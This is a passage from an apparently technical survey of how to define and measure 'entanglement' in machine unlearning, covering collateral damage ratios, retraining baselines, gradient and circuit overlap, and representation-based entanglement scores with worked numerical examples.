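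A developer could gate a language model by placing a filter in front of it that answers "I don't know" to questions about biology and lets every other question through. If the filter wrongly catches 1% of the medical questions, accuracy on medicine falls from, say, 80% to 79.2%, and if the filter is perfect, accuracy stays at 80%. As long as someone can tell which questions are about the subject being removed, D* is zero for every model and every pair of subjects, so no subjects count as entangled under the definition.

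The natural objection is that the filter leaves all the biology inside the model. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing information from a model's parameters from suppressing content in its outputs, and they classify filters as suppression. To exclude gates, the minimum must be taken only over algorithms that remove the knowledge. That requires an agreed test of removal, and the evidence so far suggests that there isn't one.

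Kaleem looked for such a test by building models whose contents were known in advance. The facts were the birthplaces of 156 invented people, each born in one of 12 cities. Forty-eight people were to be forgotten, 60 were to be retained, and 48 were controls whose birthplaces no model ever learned. Kaleem retrained some models without the forget set, so they had never contained those facts. Others went through unlearning with their lower layers frozen, so they still contained the facts, but their upper layers kept them from reaching the output.

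The models with frozen layers answered the forgotten questions about as rarely as the retrained ones. They also met the three conditions with little damage, keeping 98–100% accuracy on the retain set in GPT-2. Ordinary NPO, which can change the whole network, increased perplexity more for the same forgetting. This is a serious problem for D*, because if forgetting is judged only by a model's answers, a search for the least damage will tend to select models that have only hidden the knowledge.

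Two internal tests did distinguish the hidden facts from the absent ones. One was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read the birthplace from the model's activations. The other was relearning, in which the experimenter trains the model again on half of the forgotten people and checks whether it also recovers the other half. But the two tests gave opposite results for NPO. On Qwen3, the probe was right about 11–17% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that had never learned the facts, which suggested that NPO had removed them. Yet the NPO models relearned the facts almost as readily as the original model did, scoring 0.70 to 0.84 on a scale where a model retrained without the facts scores 0 and the original scores 1.

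These NPO models belong among the permitted algorithms, and their damage counts towards the minimum, if "removed" means that a probe finds nothing, but not if it means that relearning is no faster than learning for the first time. The models were small, each fact was a single word, and the relearning test used only one retrained model for comparison. Larger models might behave differently, but someone would still have to choose which test defines removal.

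### Dependence and excess damage

A retrained reference model helps with a different ambiguity. Take some invented accuracies on medical questions:

| Model | Accuracy on medicine (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original | 80% |
| Retrained without biology | 74% |
| Unlearned | 68% |

The drop of 12 points has two parts:

80 − 68 = (80 − 74) + (74 − 68) = 6 + 6.

The model could answer the questions behind the first 6 points only because it had read the biology articles. Perhaps they explained how cells divide, and no medical page did. A model retrained without biology loses these points too, so this part of the drop reflects how medical knowledge depends on the forget data. The other 6 points are excess damage, because the retrained model still answers those questions without biology and the unlearned model no longer does.

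Dependence comes from the training data and the way the model learns from them, so it would be the same whether the unlearning algorithm was gradient ascent or RMU. Excess damage does vary with the algorithm, and *Forgetting Has Neighbors* counts only excess damage.

Suppose another algorithm leaves accuracy on medicine at 78%. The total drop is only 2 points, but dependence is still 6, so the excess is −4. The unlearned model can answer medical questions that the retrained model can't, possibly because it retains some of the biology. A definition based on the smallest total drop would rank this result above exact retraining.

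Unlearning can also push the probability of an answer below its level in the retrained model. A model trained without any data about a person has no basis for assigning the true birthplace a lower probability than any other city. In Kaleem's experiments on Qwen3, NPO pushed the log-probability of the true city 23 to 46 units below its level in the retrained model. Even a drop of 23 units makes the answer about ten billion times less likely. Any harm done by going below the retrained model's level is excess, and comparing algorithms at equal forgetting won't reveal it if they have all gone too far.

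The split needs several retrained models, because models trained with different random seeds will not all score exactly 74%. It also compares only average scores, so the 6 points of excess could be the difference between 10% of questions that only the retrained model gets right and 4% that only the unlearned model gets right. Where no retrained model exists, excluding questions that the forget set can answer, as Ko and colleagues do, is an easy partial substitute. This catches direct dependence, but it would miss a medical fact that the model inferred by combining biology with other knowledge.

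### What "unrelated" can mean

Defining entanglement by the performance lost on unrelated domains is circular. Suppose that unlearning biology makes a model worse at French history. If the drop means that the two are entangled, and entangled domains are related, then French history was related to biology all along, and the definition doesn't apply to them. The same would be true of any other pair of domains.

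The solution is to measure relatedness before any unlearning and without using the drop, for example by the distance between texts or by human judgement of their subject matter. The claim that two texts are unrelated in subject but connected in the model could then turn out to be true or false.

An independent measure of relatedness can also produce surprising results. Xiong and colleagues scored retained news articles by how many of the people, places and things in them also appeared in the forget set. The original model did about equally well on questions from the high-overlap and low-overlap articles, but after unlearning its performance fell more on the low-overlap ones. Most people would expect the opposite. This is a single result from a small study, so it shouldn't carry much weight, but it could not have been found if relatedness had been measured by damage.

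### Damage that standard tests miss

People usually choose an evaluation set by guessing where the damage will be. Ko and colleagues wanted to find damage that such guesses miss. They tested four unlearning algorithms. They applied three of them separately to Mistral-7B to unlearn 50 harmful question-and-answer samples: LLMU (a form of gradient ascent that also trains on mismatched answers), gradient ascent with a KL penalty, and NPO with training on the retain set. For the fourth, RMU, they used a published version of Zephyr-7B that had already unlearned hazardous biology.

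They then tested two kinds of knowledge. For "adjacent" knowledge, a language model wrote harmless questions around keywords from the forget set. If a forget-set text explained how to mix an explosive, for example, a question might ask about mixing ingredients in cooking. For "latent" knowledge, they used the reinforcement-learning search described earlier, which ranged more widely. Filtering left 105 or 161 adjacent questions and 75 to 350 latent ones, depending on the algorithm. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 10.

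The table gives accuracy on MMLU and average grades before and after unlearning, with the share of answers that received the lowest grade afterwards.

| Algorithm | MMLU | Adjacent questions | Latent questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMU | 53.5% → 51.2% | 7.3 → 3.5 (38.5% lowest) | 5.9 → 1.1 (89.4% lowest) |
| Gradient ascent + KL | 53.5% → 51.6% | 7.3 → 2.3 (75.2% lowest) | 6.1 → 1.1 (89.4% lowest) |
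| NPO + retain training | 53.5% → 53.6% | 7.3 → 3.7 (31.7% lowest) | 6.2 → 1.2 (82.3% lowest) |
| RMU | 58.5% → 57.4% | 7.8 → 4.5 (45.7% lowest) | 7.7 → 1.0 (98.7% lowest) |

The damage is slight when measured by MMLU, with none for NPO, but severe under every algorithm when measured by the adjacent questions. Someone who defined entanglement by the drop could therefore reach almost any conclusion about these models by choosing the test.

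The search kept only questions that had already produced gibberish, so the 98.7% figure is not a failure rate for ordinary questions. The results for adjacent questions are more informative because the experimenters wrote those questions without considering how any unlearned model would respond.

The latent questions found for RMU are nearly all about viruses, vaccines and related research, which is close to the forget set, so the 98.7% doesn't concern unrelated knowledge either. For the other three algorithms, the search reached distant topics, including cooking, folklore and entertainment. When asked how to tell whether a mushroom is edible, one model kept repeating the word "here". It can no longer answer that question, but the reply doesn't show whether it has lost the knowledge, because it might still pick the right option in a multiple-choice test.

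Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the damage by changing the retain set. They replaced most of it with 600 of the latent questions and 100 of the adjacent ones, and ran LLMU again. The average grade on those adjacent questions rose from 3.4 to 6.1, and on the latent ones from 1.1 to 2.2. A new search then found other questions on which 87% of the answers got the lowest grade, hardly better than before. Adding known failures to the retain set therefore reduced the measured drop but did little to prevent failures on other questions. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) offers preliminary evidence of similar gaps in models that handle images as well as text.

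### Asymmetry and fragile knowledge

An asymmetry like that of ρ can have several causes. Suppose that unlearning biology lowers a model's medicine score by 8 points, while unlearning medicine lowers its biology score by only 2 (these and the following figures are invented). Medicine may depend on biology more than biology depends on medicine, since doctors need to know about cells but botanists don't need to know about surgery. The difference could also arise because one forget set is larger or more disruptive than the other.

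A third possibility is that medicine is simply fragile. Some knowledge may fall under any disturbance, perhaps because the model learned it poorly or because the test demands long and careful answers. To check, the experimenter can unlearn several subjects that have no connection with medicine, such as astronomy and music, to the same level of forgetting. If medicine loses 7 points on average, then only 1 of the 8 points is specific to biology:

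specific damage = drop on E after unlearning F − average drop on E after unlearning unrelated sets.

If biology loses 1 point in the same control runs, then 1 of the 2 points it lost is specific to medicine. The specific damage is then 1 point in each direction, and the apparent asymmetry came entirely from fragility. A one-way dependence would remain after the subtraction. Choosing the control subjects again requires a measure of relatedness that doesn't rely on the drop.

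This correction treats all forget sets as equally disruptive. If unlearning biology lowers scores in every subject more than unlearning astronomy does, the excess will look like a special tie between biology and each subject. Comparing the drops in another subject, such as history, can remove this effect. If unlearning biology lowers the history score by 2 points and unlearning the control sets does too, biology is no more disruptive in general, and the 1-point excess for medicine remains.

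Kaleem ran a related control using the 48 people whose birthplaces no model had learned. There was no knowledge to remove, so any fall in the probability of their supposed birthplaces must be general damage. This damage made up about two thirds of the fall that NPO caused for the people to be forgotten on GPT-2, and between 30% and 43% on Qwen3. RMU caused almost no general damage on Qwen3. The control concerned the forgotten facts and not a neighbouring subject, but it shows how much of a measured change can be unrelated to the particular knowledge involved.

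### Frequency in the training data

How often the knowledge appeared in the training data can also distort the comparison. Krishnan and colleagues trained small models (20 to 210 million parameters) on 10,000 invented biographies, with one group of people appearing ten times as often as the others. They then made the models unlearn the answers to questions about either the frequent or the infrequent group.

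In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20% for both groups. When asked to complete a sentence from a biography, the model still did about 20 percentage points better on the frequent group. This pattern held across the four model sizes for gradient ascent and for a variant of NPO. Training the model to answer "I don't know", however, left the biographies almost intact for both groups.

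Krishnan and colleagues found a similar effect in OLMo-7B, whose training data are public. They sorted real facts, such as capital cities and book authors, by how often the two names in each fact occurred near each other in those data. The frequent facts were at least 100 times as common as the rare ones. For the same loss of general performance, the model forgot the frequent facts less.

A forget set of facts that appear often in the training data can have a higher ρ without any closer tie between the subjects. Suppose one forget set contains rare facts and another contains frequent ones, and unlearning either raises the loss on medicine by 0.3. If the loss on the forget set itself rises by 1.0 for the rare facts and 0.5 for the frequent ones, ρ is 0.3 for the rare facts and 0.6 for the frequent ones. Unlearning both sets to the same degree before comparing them doesn't remove the problem,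 because the frequent facts then need a stronger run, which is likely to do more harm elsewhere. A fair comparison between two subjects would use forget sets matched for frequency, but few developers can count occurrences in the training data of the models they use.

The frequency of the damaged knowledge might matter too. Rarely mentioned medical facts could be the first lost when a model unlearns anything. Krishnan and colleagues varied only the frequency of the facts to be forgotten, so they did not test this possibility.

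## Shared gradients and shared circuits

A measured drop in performance depends on the whole unlearning run. An alternative is to examine the original model and call two subjects entangled if it relies on the same parameters for both. For a very small unlearning step, this definition is closely related to the collateral damage ratio ρ.

### From damage to gradients

The gradient of a loss is a list with one number for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Let g_f be the gradient of the loss on the forget set and g_e the gradient of the loss on the evaluation set, both at the original model. One step of gradient ascent adds η·g_f to the parameters, where η is a small positive step size. Ignoring terms in η² and beyond,

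rise in evaluation loss ≈ η · (g_e·g_f), and

rise in forget loss ≈ η · (g_f·g_f) = η‖g_f‖².

The dot product g_e·g_f multiplies the two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. Dividing the first line by the second cancels η, so as the step shrinks,

ρ → g_e·g_f / ‖g_f‖².

This is a derivation, not an experimental result. *Confess What You Know* (2026) gives the first line and states that it predicts only the sign and relative order of the effects on different datasets, not the course of a full run. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) gives the reverse case, in which a step that lowers the loss on retained data also lowers the forget loss if the dot product is positive, and raises it if negative.

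A parameter contributes to ρ only if both losses are sensitive to it. Shared parameters therefore make damage possible but don't guarantee it, because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

An equivalent form of the limit is

ρ → cos φ · ‖g_e‖ / ‖g_f‖,

where φ is the angle between the gradients. The cosine is the same in both directions, so for a tiny step all the asymmetry of ρ comes from the lengths. If the cosine is 0.3 and g_e is twice as long as g_f, then ρ is 0.6 for unlearning F and 0.15 for unlearning E. A subject with a long gradient will look entangled with almost everything, which is one form of the fragility discussed earlier. Su and colleagues saw a pattern like this across ten domains under NPO and UNDIAL. Some evaluation domains were more vulnerable than others, and some forget domains did broader damage. Gradient length is one possible explanation.

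Most training runs don't take plain gradient steps. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, enlarges the step for parameters whose recent gradients have been small. If the optimizer multiplies g_f by a matrix P, the same calculation gives

ρ → g_eᵀP g_f / g_fᵀP g_f.

P doesn't cancel, so ρ depends on the optimizer even as the step size approaches zero. Freezing some parameters is a special case in which P is diagonal, with ones for the trainable parameters and zeros for the frozen ones.

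### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, w1 and w2, both equal to 1. Its recall of the forget fact depends on the sum w1 + w2, and its recall of a kept fact depends on w1 alone. Let the forget fact's loss rise by one unit when the sum falls by one unit, and the kept fact's loss rise by one unit when w1 falls by one unit. Then g_f = (−1, −1) and g_e = (−1, 0), so plain gradient ascent has ρ = 1/2. The table compares it with three other updates that achieve the same forgetting.

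| Update | New w1 | New w2 | Rise in forget loss | Rise in loss on kept fact | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient ascent | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1/2 |
| Change only w2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Change only w1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Raise w1, lower w2 | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.1 | −1/2 |

The model and the facts are the same in every row, yet ρ runs from −1/2 to 1.

Now suppose the kept fact also depends on w1 + w2. The two gradients are identical, and ρ is 1 for every update that raises the forget loss, so no optimizer or choice of frozen weights can separate the two facts.

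A developer can't tell which of these situations they are in from the value of ρ under plain ascent. If the kept fact depends on w1 + w2 but its loss is only half as sensitive, its gradient is (−1/2, −1/2) and ρ is 1/2 for every update. The first row of the table has the same value, but the damage there was entirely avoidable. The cosine distinguishes the two cases, since it is 1 here and about 0.71 in the first row.

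The way a model stores its weights also affects ρ. If the model stored w2 as 3v and trained v instead, it would give the same answers, but ρ under plain ascent would be 1/10 instead of 1/2.

To first order, some update can raise the forget loss without changing the evaluation loss unless the gradients of the two losses lie along the same line. With billions of parameters, two different subjects will almost never have exactly parallel gradients. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that perfect unlearning is possible in principle as long as the gradients on the target and on other data differ. The least possible damage would then be zero for nearly every pair of subjects, even without a filter on the questions.

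The harmless update has to be longer than plain ascent to produce the same forgetting, though. In the table, plain ascent moves the weights by 0.14, while changing only w2 moves them by 0.2. If the cosine between the gradients were 0.99, the harmless update would have to be about seven times as long. A limit on step length would therefore force some damage. This is one way to interpret the claim in *How Hard Can It Be?* that the dot product of the forget and retain gradients determines the minimum loss of retained performance for a given gain in forgetting.

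Restricting an update to certain directions can also force damage. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) breaks the update to a weight matrix into separate directions. It proves that along any direction where the forget and retain gradients conflict significantly, a small enough update that improves one objective must worsen the other.

### Why the linear picture fails over many steps

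The gradients are computed at the original model's parameters, and they change as the parameters move. Suppose the loss on a kept fact is ½(w1 − 1)² and training has brought it to its minimum, at w1 = 1. The gradient there is zero, so the formula predicts no damage from any update. This is nearly right if w1 falls by 0.1, which raises the loss by only 0.005. Lowering w1 by 1, ten times as far, raises the loss by 0.5, which is a hundred times as much.

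The formula can predict a slight improvement on the retained data as a whole. At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of the forget data and the remaining data, each weighted by its share of the tokens, sum to zero. If the forget data is biology and makes up 3.7% of the tokens, the gradient of the remaining data is −(0.037/0.963)·g_f, and ρ is about −0.04. Language models rarely reach such a minimum, and the result for a single subject such as medicine can differ greatly from the average. Still, the calculation suggests that much of the broad damage seen in practice builds up after the first step.

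Linear regression is an exception because the direction of the update never changes. The prediction for an input x is x·θ, and each step of gradient ascent on a deleted example x_f moves θ along x_f. The prediction for x therefore changes in proportion to x·x_f, however many steps the algorithm takes. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* proves for this case that the unnecessary damage, measured against retraining, concentrates on examples close to the deleted one. *What Should LLMs Forget* credits Dolgova and Stich (2026) with a related theoretical result that connects damage to the similarity between a retained example and the "forget subspace". In a language model, the update direction can change from one step to the next.

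### Gradient similarity and ripple effects

An early test of the gradient idea concerned knowledge editing, which changes a fact in a model instead of removing it. If an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the model should also start to answer that he speaks Arabic. Editing methods usually succeed on the fact itself but often fail on such consequences. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, tried to explain the failures with a measure called GradSim:

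GradSim(x, y) = cos(∇P(answer x | question x), ∇P(answer y | question y)),

where ∇P is the gradient of the probability that the model gives to an answer. They applied two editing methods to GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7B and measured how far each edit spread to related facts. One of their measures divides the change in the log-probability of the related fact by the change for the edited fact, so it has the same form as ρ.

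The correlation between GradSim and the spread of the edit reached 0.85 in the best case. The data points fell into two clusters, probably successful and failed edits, so part of that correlation may come from the gap between the clusters rather than a steady relation within them. GradSim was also high for some mistakes. For example, the edited models completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", and the gradients of the plain and negated statements were very similar. In a bilingual model, edits in one language carried over poorly to the other, and GradSim between the two versions was mostly near zero.

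In an appendix, Qin and colleagues report no significant correlation between GradSim and the change in log-probability on two tasks where the other fact should have stayed the same. They took this as confirmation that GradSim matters where knowledge is supposed to change. Of their results, this one is the closest to collateral damage, and it is discouraging for anyone who wants to predict unlearning damage, which consists of changes to facts that should have stayed the same. They also acknowledge that the study establishes only correlations.

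### The gradient effect during a run

Wang and colleagues track gradients throughout an unlearning run instead of only at the start. Their "G-effect" at step t is

∇R(D)ᵀ ∇L_u(D_u),

where L_u is the objective that the algorithm minimizes on the forget set D_u, and R is the loss on whichever dataset D the experimenter wants to examine. A negative value means that the step makes the model worse on D. Under gradient ascent, the G-effect is −‖g_f‖² for the forget set and −g_r·g_f for the retained data, where g_r is the gradient on the retained data. Dividing the second by the first gives the ρ of a plain gradient step at that point in the run.

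In one experiment, Llama-2-7B unlearned 5% of the TOFU authors in about 60 steps. Under gradient ascent, the G-effect on the forget set fell from about zero to −350,000. The G-effect on the retained data followed a similar course at a similar scale, so ρ for those steps must have been around 1, and the algorithm was barely selective. The worst damage came between steps 20 and 40. Later in the run, values near zero meant that little further damage was occurring, but the earlier damage remained.

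The G-effect was much larger in the first 11 layers than in the middle and later ones. Wang and colleagues infer that gradient ascent distorts general knowledge stored in the early layers. The measurement doesn't show what those layers store, so this interpretation relies on earlier research.

They attribute the damage mainly to a factor of 1/p in the gradient of log p, where p is the probability of a token that the model is supposed to forget. This factor grows from 2 to 1,000 as p falls from 0.5 to 0.001, but it somewhat overstates the effect because the gradient of p shrinks as p does. The gradient with respect to the model's output scores levels off in size but doesn't approach zero, so the algorithm keeps changing the model long after it has forgotten the text.

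Their remedy weights each token by a power of p, so that tokens count for less once the model has forgotten them. Ordinary and weighted ascent were both run with a KL penalty on retained texts. A score for knowledge of the forget set fell from 0.77 to 0.00 under ordinary ascent and to 0.01 under weighted ascent. The same score for retained knowledge fell from 0.83 to 0.03 under ordinary ascent, but only to 0.47 under weighted ascent. Both runs began with the same model and texts, so more than half of the damage from ordinary ascent was avoidable.

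Small G-effects can also add up over many steps, so a low value at one step doesn't show that the total effect will be small. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out a matrix that depends on second derivatives, which describe how the gradients change. Including it might make the measure more accurate but would require much more computation. Their benchmark runs used a version of Adam, and the formula also omits Adam's rescaling. The detailed analysis compares algorithms on one forget set, so it doesn't test whether a developer can use the G-effect to identify which subjects are most at risk.

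### Projecting gradients

A harmless direction nearly always exists to first order, and gradient projection calculates it by subtracting from an update the part that would change a protected loss. In the two-weight example, subtracting from g_f its component along g_e leaves (0, −1), which changes only w2.

Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, tested projection mostly on image classifiers. They divide the retain set into an adjacent part, closely tied to the forget set, and a remote part with the rest. The experimenter chooses this split. In one experiment, a model sorted photographs from 100 classes into 20 broader groups, and the forget set was the class "aquarium fish". The adjacent set held the other four classes in the "fish" group, and the remote set held the remaining 95. Adjacent and forgotten pictures were therefore tied very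 strongly, because they had the same correct label.

Dividing the retained data this way reveals damage that an average would hide. DELETE, an existing method, reduced accuracy on the aquarium fish to 0% and kept it at 98.4% on the remote training pictures, but accuracy on the other fish fell from 100% to 3.6%. The average accuracy over all 99 retained classes is still about 94.5%.

Jingpu Cheng and colleagues propose a method with two stages. The first raises the forget loss while holding the remote loss steady. The second repairs the adjacent set with the update

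−η · (g_adj − projection of g_adj onto the span of g_f and g_rem),

where g_adj and g_rem are the gradients on the adjacent and remote sets. They prove that a small step of this kind changes the forget and remote losses only by an amount of order η², while the adjacent loss falls in proportion to η.

In practice the average forget loss stayed steady, but accuracy on the forget set climbed again, to 18.9% on the training pictures and 14.3% on new ones. Repairing the adjacent set had lowered the loss on the forgotten pictures that most resembled it, while the loss on the other forgotten pictures rose enough to keep the average steady. Suppose two forgotten pictures each have a loss of 5, and the model gets both wrong. If the losses become 0.1 and 9.9, the average is still 5, but the model now gets the first one right.

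To prevent this, they also penalize changes in the whole distribution of losses. The penalty uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which here means sorting the old and new losses and taking the root mean square of the differences between matching positions. For the two pictures, the distance is 4.9, even though the average loss hasn't changed. With the penalty, accuracy on the forget set was 0% on the training pictures and 2.3% on new ones. The fish stayed forgotten, but accuracy on new adjacent pictures was 78%, compared with 87% without the penalty.

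The boundary between adjacent and remote doesn't have to be exact. The method still worked when a random 20% of examples were moved across it, and it worked about as well when the adjacent set consisted of retained pictures that were often among the nearest neighbours of forgotten ones in the model's output features. But reducing accuracy to zero goes beyond the retraining standard. A model retrained without the training pictures of aquarium fish still placed 38% of them in the right group, presumably because it had seen other fish. The paper's stated goal is maximum forgetting rather than imitation of such a model. Its one language experiment used a classifier of toxic sentences, so the results may not carry over to models that generate text.

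### Circuits and the difficulty of forgetting

A gradient has a separate value for each parameter, while circuit analysis looks for larger structures. A circuit is a small part of a model's network of components and connections that largely accounts for its behaviour on a particular task. Two subjects might be entangled because their circuits overlap.

Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, use circuits to estimate how hard a fact is to forget. They first run an unlearning algorithm several times to find examples that are consistently easy or hard to unlearn, and extract a reference circuit for each group from the original model. They then extract the circuit for any other example and measure its similarity to the easy reference (s_E) and the hard one (s_H). The circuit-guided unlearning difficulty is

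CUD = (1 − s_E) / ((1 − s_E) + (1 − s_H)).

An example with s_E = 0.8 and s_H = 0.4 scores 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, towards the easy end of the scale from 0 to 1. The reference circuits depend on running an unlearning algorithm, although Jiali Cheng and colleagues describe the score as independent of the algorithm. Switching from gradient difference to UNDIAL produced scores that correlated at 0.76 with the originals.

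They tested the score by choosing easy and hard forget sets from TOFU and unlearning them with four algorithms at unchanged settings. The table shows changes calculated from their averages, assuming that the original model's scores (22.0 for forgetting and 79.3 for retention) apply to all three sets.

| Forget set | Gain in forgetting score | Loss in retain score | Loss ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|
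| Easy | 39.1 | 11.3 | 0.29 |
| Default | 35.8 | 12.6 | 0.35 |
| Hard | 21.7 | 15.0 | 0.69 |

The ratio of damage to forgetting in the last column resembles ρ. It is about twice as high for the hard set as for the default, mostly because forgetting was about 40% lower. Damage was also about a fifth greater. The score therefore mainly predicts resistance to forgetting.

The circuits for hard examples relied more on later layers and on direct connections to the output. Jiali Cheng and colleagues suggest that these examples are more strongly entangled with the model's internal representations. But CUD never compares the circuit for a forgotten fact with the circuit for a retained one, so it can't show that they share anything. CUD also had a correlation of −0.27 with an existing difficulty score, which measures how much small changes to the parameters affect an example's likelihood. Examples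 rated hard on one score were therefore slightly more likely to be rated easy on the other.

### Components that two tasks both need

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CLUE*, do compare the two circuits. They extract one for the forget set and one for the retain set, and translate both into logical formulas. Each component, which they call a neuron, takes the value 1 if unlearning should preserve it and 0 if it should change. A solver then looks for values that satisfy

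Φ_f ∧ Φ_r ∧ (¬output_f) ∧ (output_r),

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not", and Φ_f and Φ_r describe the connections in the two circuits. In words, the forget circuit must stop working while the retain circuit continues to work. Components that can't satisfy both demands are "conflict neurons".

A forget circuit and a retain circuit can share a component without conflicting. Suppose the retain circuit needs component A, and the forget circuit needs both A and B. Changing B disables the forget circuit and leaves the retain circuit intact. But if the forget circuit works with either A or B, the unlearning algorithm has to disable both, and A becomes a conflict neuron.

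Some components add their inputs instead of following either rule. In the forget circuit, CLUE treats these as if any one input were enough. It would therefore mark w1 in the two-weight example as a conflict, even though changing w2 alone removes the forget fact without damage. Chen and colleagues argue that this simplification doesn't interfere with unlearning, but it could inflate the count of conflicts.

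The CLUE experiments used Zephyr-7B, with hazardous questions about cybersecurity or biology as the forget set and one of four ordinary language tasks as the retain set. The table gives the share of neurons in conflict before unlearning.

| Retain task | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving pronouns (Winogrande) | 32.3% | 32.3% |
| Judging sentiment (SST-2) | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| Recognizing implication (RTE) | 43.1% | 43.1% |
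| Logical operations (Bool) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The two columns are almost identical. The conflict share evidently depended on the retain task and hardly at all on whether the model was meant to forget cybersecurity or biology. Perhaps the model uses the same general mechanisms to read and answer questions in both forget sets. Whatever the reason, these figures don't measure a specific link between two subjects.

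Conflict shares don't track damage in any simple way either. Sentiment had the highest conflict share of the four tasks, but its accuracy fell the least, from 72.7% to 63.2%, when the model unlearned cybersecurity under an algorithm that trains it to give replacement answers. Four tasks are too few to rule out a relation, and the algorithm also trained on the retain task, which would have limited the damage.

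Locating the conflicts still helped protect the chosen task. CLUE first trains the neurons that only the forget circuit needs, then trains the conflict neurons on both objectives. When Chen and colleagues let the second stage change every parameter instead, accuracy on sentiment was 26 points lower. The training also reduced the conflict share for cybersecurity and sentiment from 44.2% to 28.0%, so the share describes the model only at the time it is measured.

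This protection didn't extend far beyond the retain task. In the cybersecurity and sentiment experiment, CLUE raised accuracy on sentiment to 91%, but average accuracy on seven other tests fell from 62.4% to 38.8%.

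## Distance and overlap between internal representations

Analyses of gradients and circuits locate entanglement in a model's parameters and connections. Some researchers instead look for it in representations, the activation vectors that the model produces for different texts. If texts about biology and texts about medicine produce similar vectors, an update that changes how the model processes one set of texts will probably affect how it processes the other. A developer could measure how close or how mixed the two sets of vectors are before unlearning anything, because this requires only the original model and the texts.

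### The entanglement score

Zhao and colleagues proposed such a measure in 2024, adapting one from earlier research on learned representations. Let φ_i be the representation of example i in the original model. Let μ_F and μ_R be the mean representations of the forget set F and the retain set R, and let μ be the mean over both sets together. The entanglement score is

ES = (V_F + V_R) / [½(‖μ_F − μ‖² + ‖μ_R − μ‖²)], with

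V_F = (1/|F|) · Σ ‖φ_i − μ_F‖² over the forget set, and

V_R = (1/|R|) · Σ ‖φ_i − μ_R‖² over the retain set.

V_F and V_R are the average squared distances of each set's points from that set's mean, so they measure the spread within each set. The denominator is larger when the two means are further from the overall mean. ES is therefore high when both sets are widely spread and their means are close together.

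Suppose each representation is a single number, so every example is a point on a line. The retain points stay at 0 and 2 while the forget points move closer.

| Forget points | Means (forget, retain) | V_F + V_R | Denominator | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 6 | 5, 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 4 | 3, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2, 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 8 |

For sets of equal size, the formula simplifies to 4(V_F + V_R)/Δ², where Δ is the distance between the two means. Halving that distance multiplies the score by four.

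A low ES limits how much the two sets can overlap across a boundary halfway between their means. For sets of equal size, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how many points can lie far from their mean, implies that the share of forget points on the retain side and the share of retain points on the forget side add up to no more than ES. If ES is 0.1, at most a tenth of the points in either set can be on the wrong side. The bound gives no information when ES is above 2, because two shares can never add up to more than 2.

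### The experiment on image classifiers

Zhao and colleagues tested the score on image classifiers, using the representations in the layer just before the output. Because they had no direct way to pick a forget set with a chosen ES, they ranked all the training images by their distance from the overall mean. The 3,000 most distant images formed the low-ES forget set, and blocks of 3,000 further down the ranking formed the medium- and high-ES sets. The table gives the scores for two standard collections of small photographs, one with 10 classes and the other with 100.

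| Dataset | Low ES | Medium ES | High ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 310 | 1,077 | 1,612 |
| CIFAR-100 | 964 | 2,831 | 3,877 |

A "tug-of-war" score compares each unlearned model's accuracy with that of a retrained model on the forget set, the retain set and new test images. If the accuracies differ by 5, 10 and 2 percentage points, the score is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.84. A perfect match scores 1. Each algorithm was tuned separately for each forget set, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the results.

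All the algorithms did worse on the high-ES forget sets than on the low-ES sets. Two algorithms that train the model to mislabel the forgotten images did especially badly at high ES. Zhao and colleagues suggest that when a forgotten image and a retained image are close neighbours, teaching the model a wrong label for the first also teaches it that label for the second.

ES values have no common scale across datasets. The "low" score on CIFAR-100 is 964, nearly the same as the "medium" score of 1,077 on CIFAR-10. A developer who knew only that a forget set had an ES of 1,000 could not tell whether unlearning it would be easy or moderately hard.

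The tug-of-war score also doesn't isolate collateral damage. It falls if the model loses retained knowledge, but just as much if the model forgets too little or too much of the forget set. A lower score at high ES therefore shows that unlearning went worse overall, but not how much of the decline came from damage to the retain set.

Another difficulty is that the forget sets differed in memorization as well as ES. An example's memorization score is the probability that a model labels it correctly after training on it, minus that probability when the example is left out of training. On CIFAR-10, the average score rose from 0.08 in the low-ES set to 0.13 in the medium and 0.39 in the high. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 0.16 to 0.22 and 0.32. In separate experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that most algorithms have more trouble with highly memorized forget sets, so memorization may account for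 part of the apparent effect of ES. It can't explain the failures of the two relabelling algorithms, though, because they did better on highly memorized sets. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that position in the representation space matters.

Those separate experiments also supply a counterexample. Zhao and colleagues chose forget sets by memorization score alone and then calculated ES for each.

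| Dataset | Low memorization | Medium memorization | High memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21,134 | 32,786 | 14,737 |
| CIFAR-100 | 30,029 | 58,683 | 20,529 |

All six values are far above the "high" scores in the first experiment. Yet the low-memorization sets were so easy that leaving the original model unchanged was acceptable, since a retrained model would have labelled most of those images correctly anyway. The high-memorization sets were the hardest for most algorithms and had the lowest ES of the three. Zhao and colleagues conclude that entanglement and memorization are distinct factors, which seems right. This means ES can't rank forget sets by difficulty unless they have similar levels of memorization.

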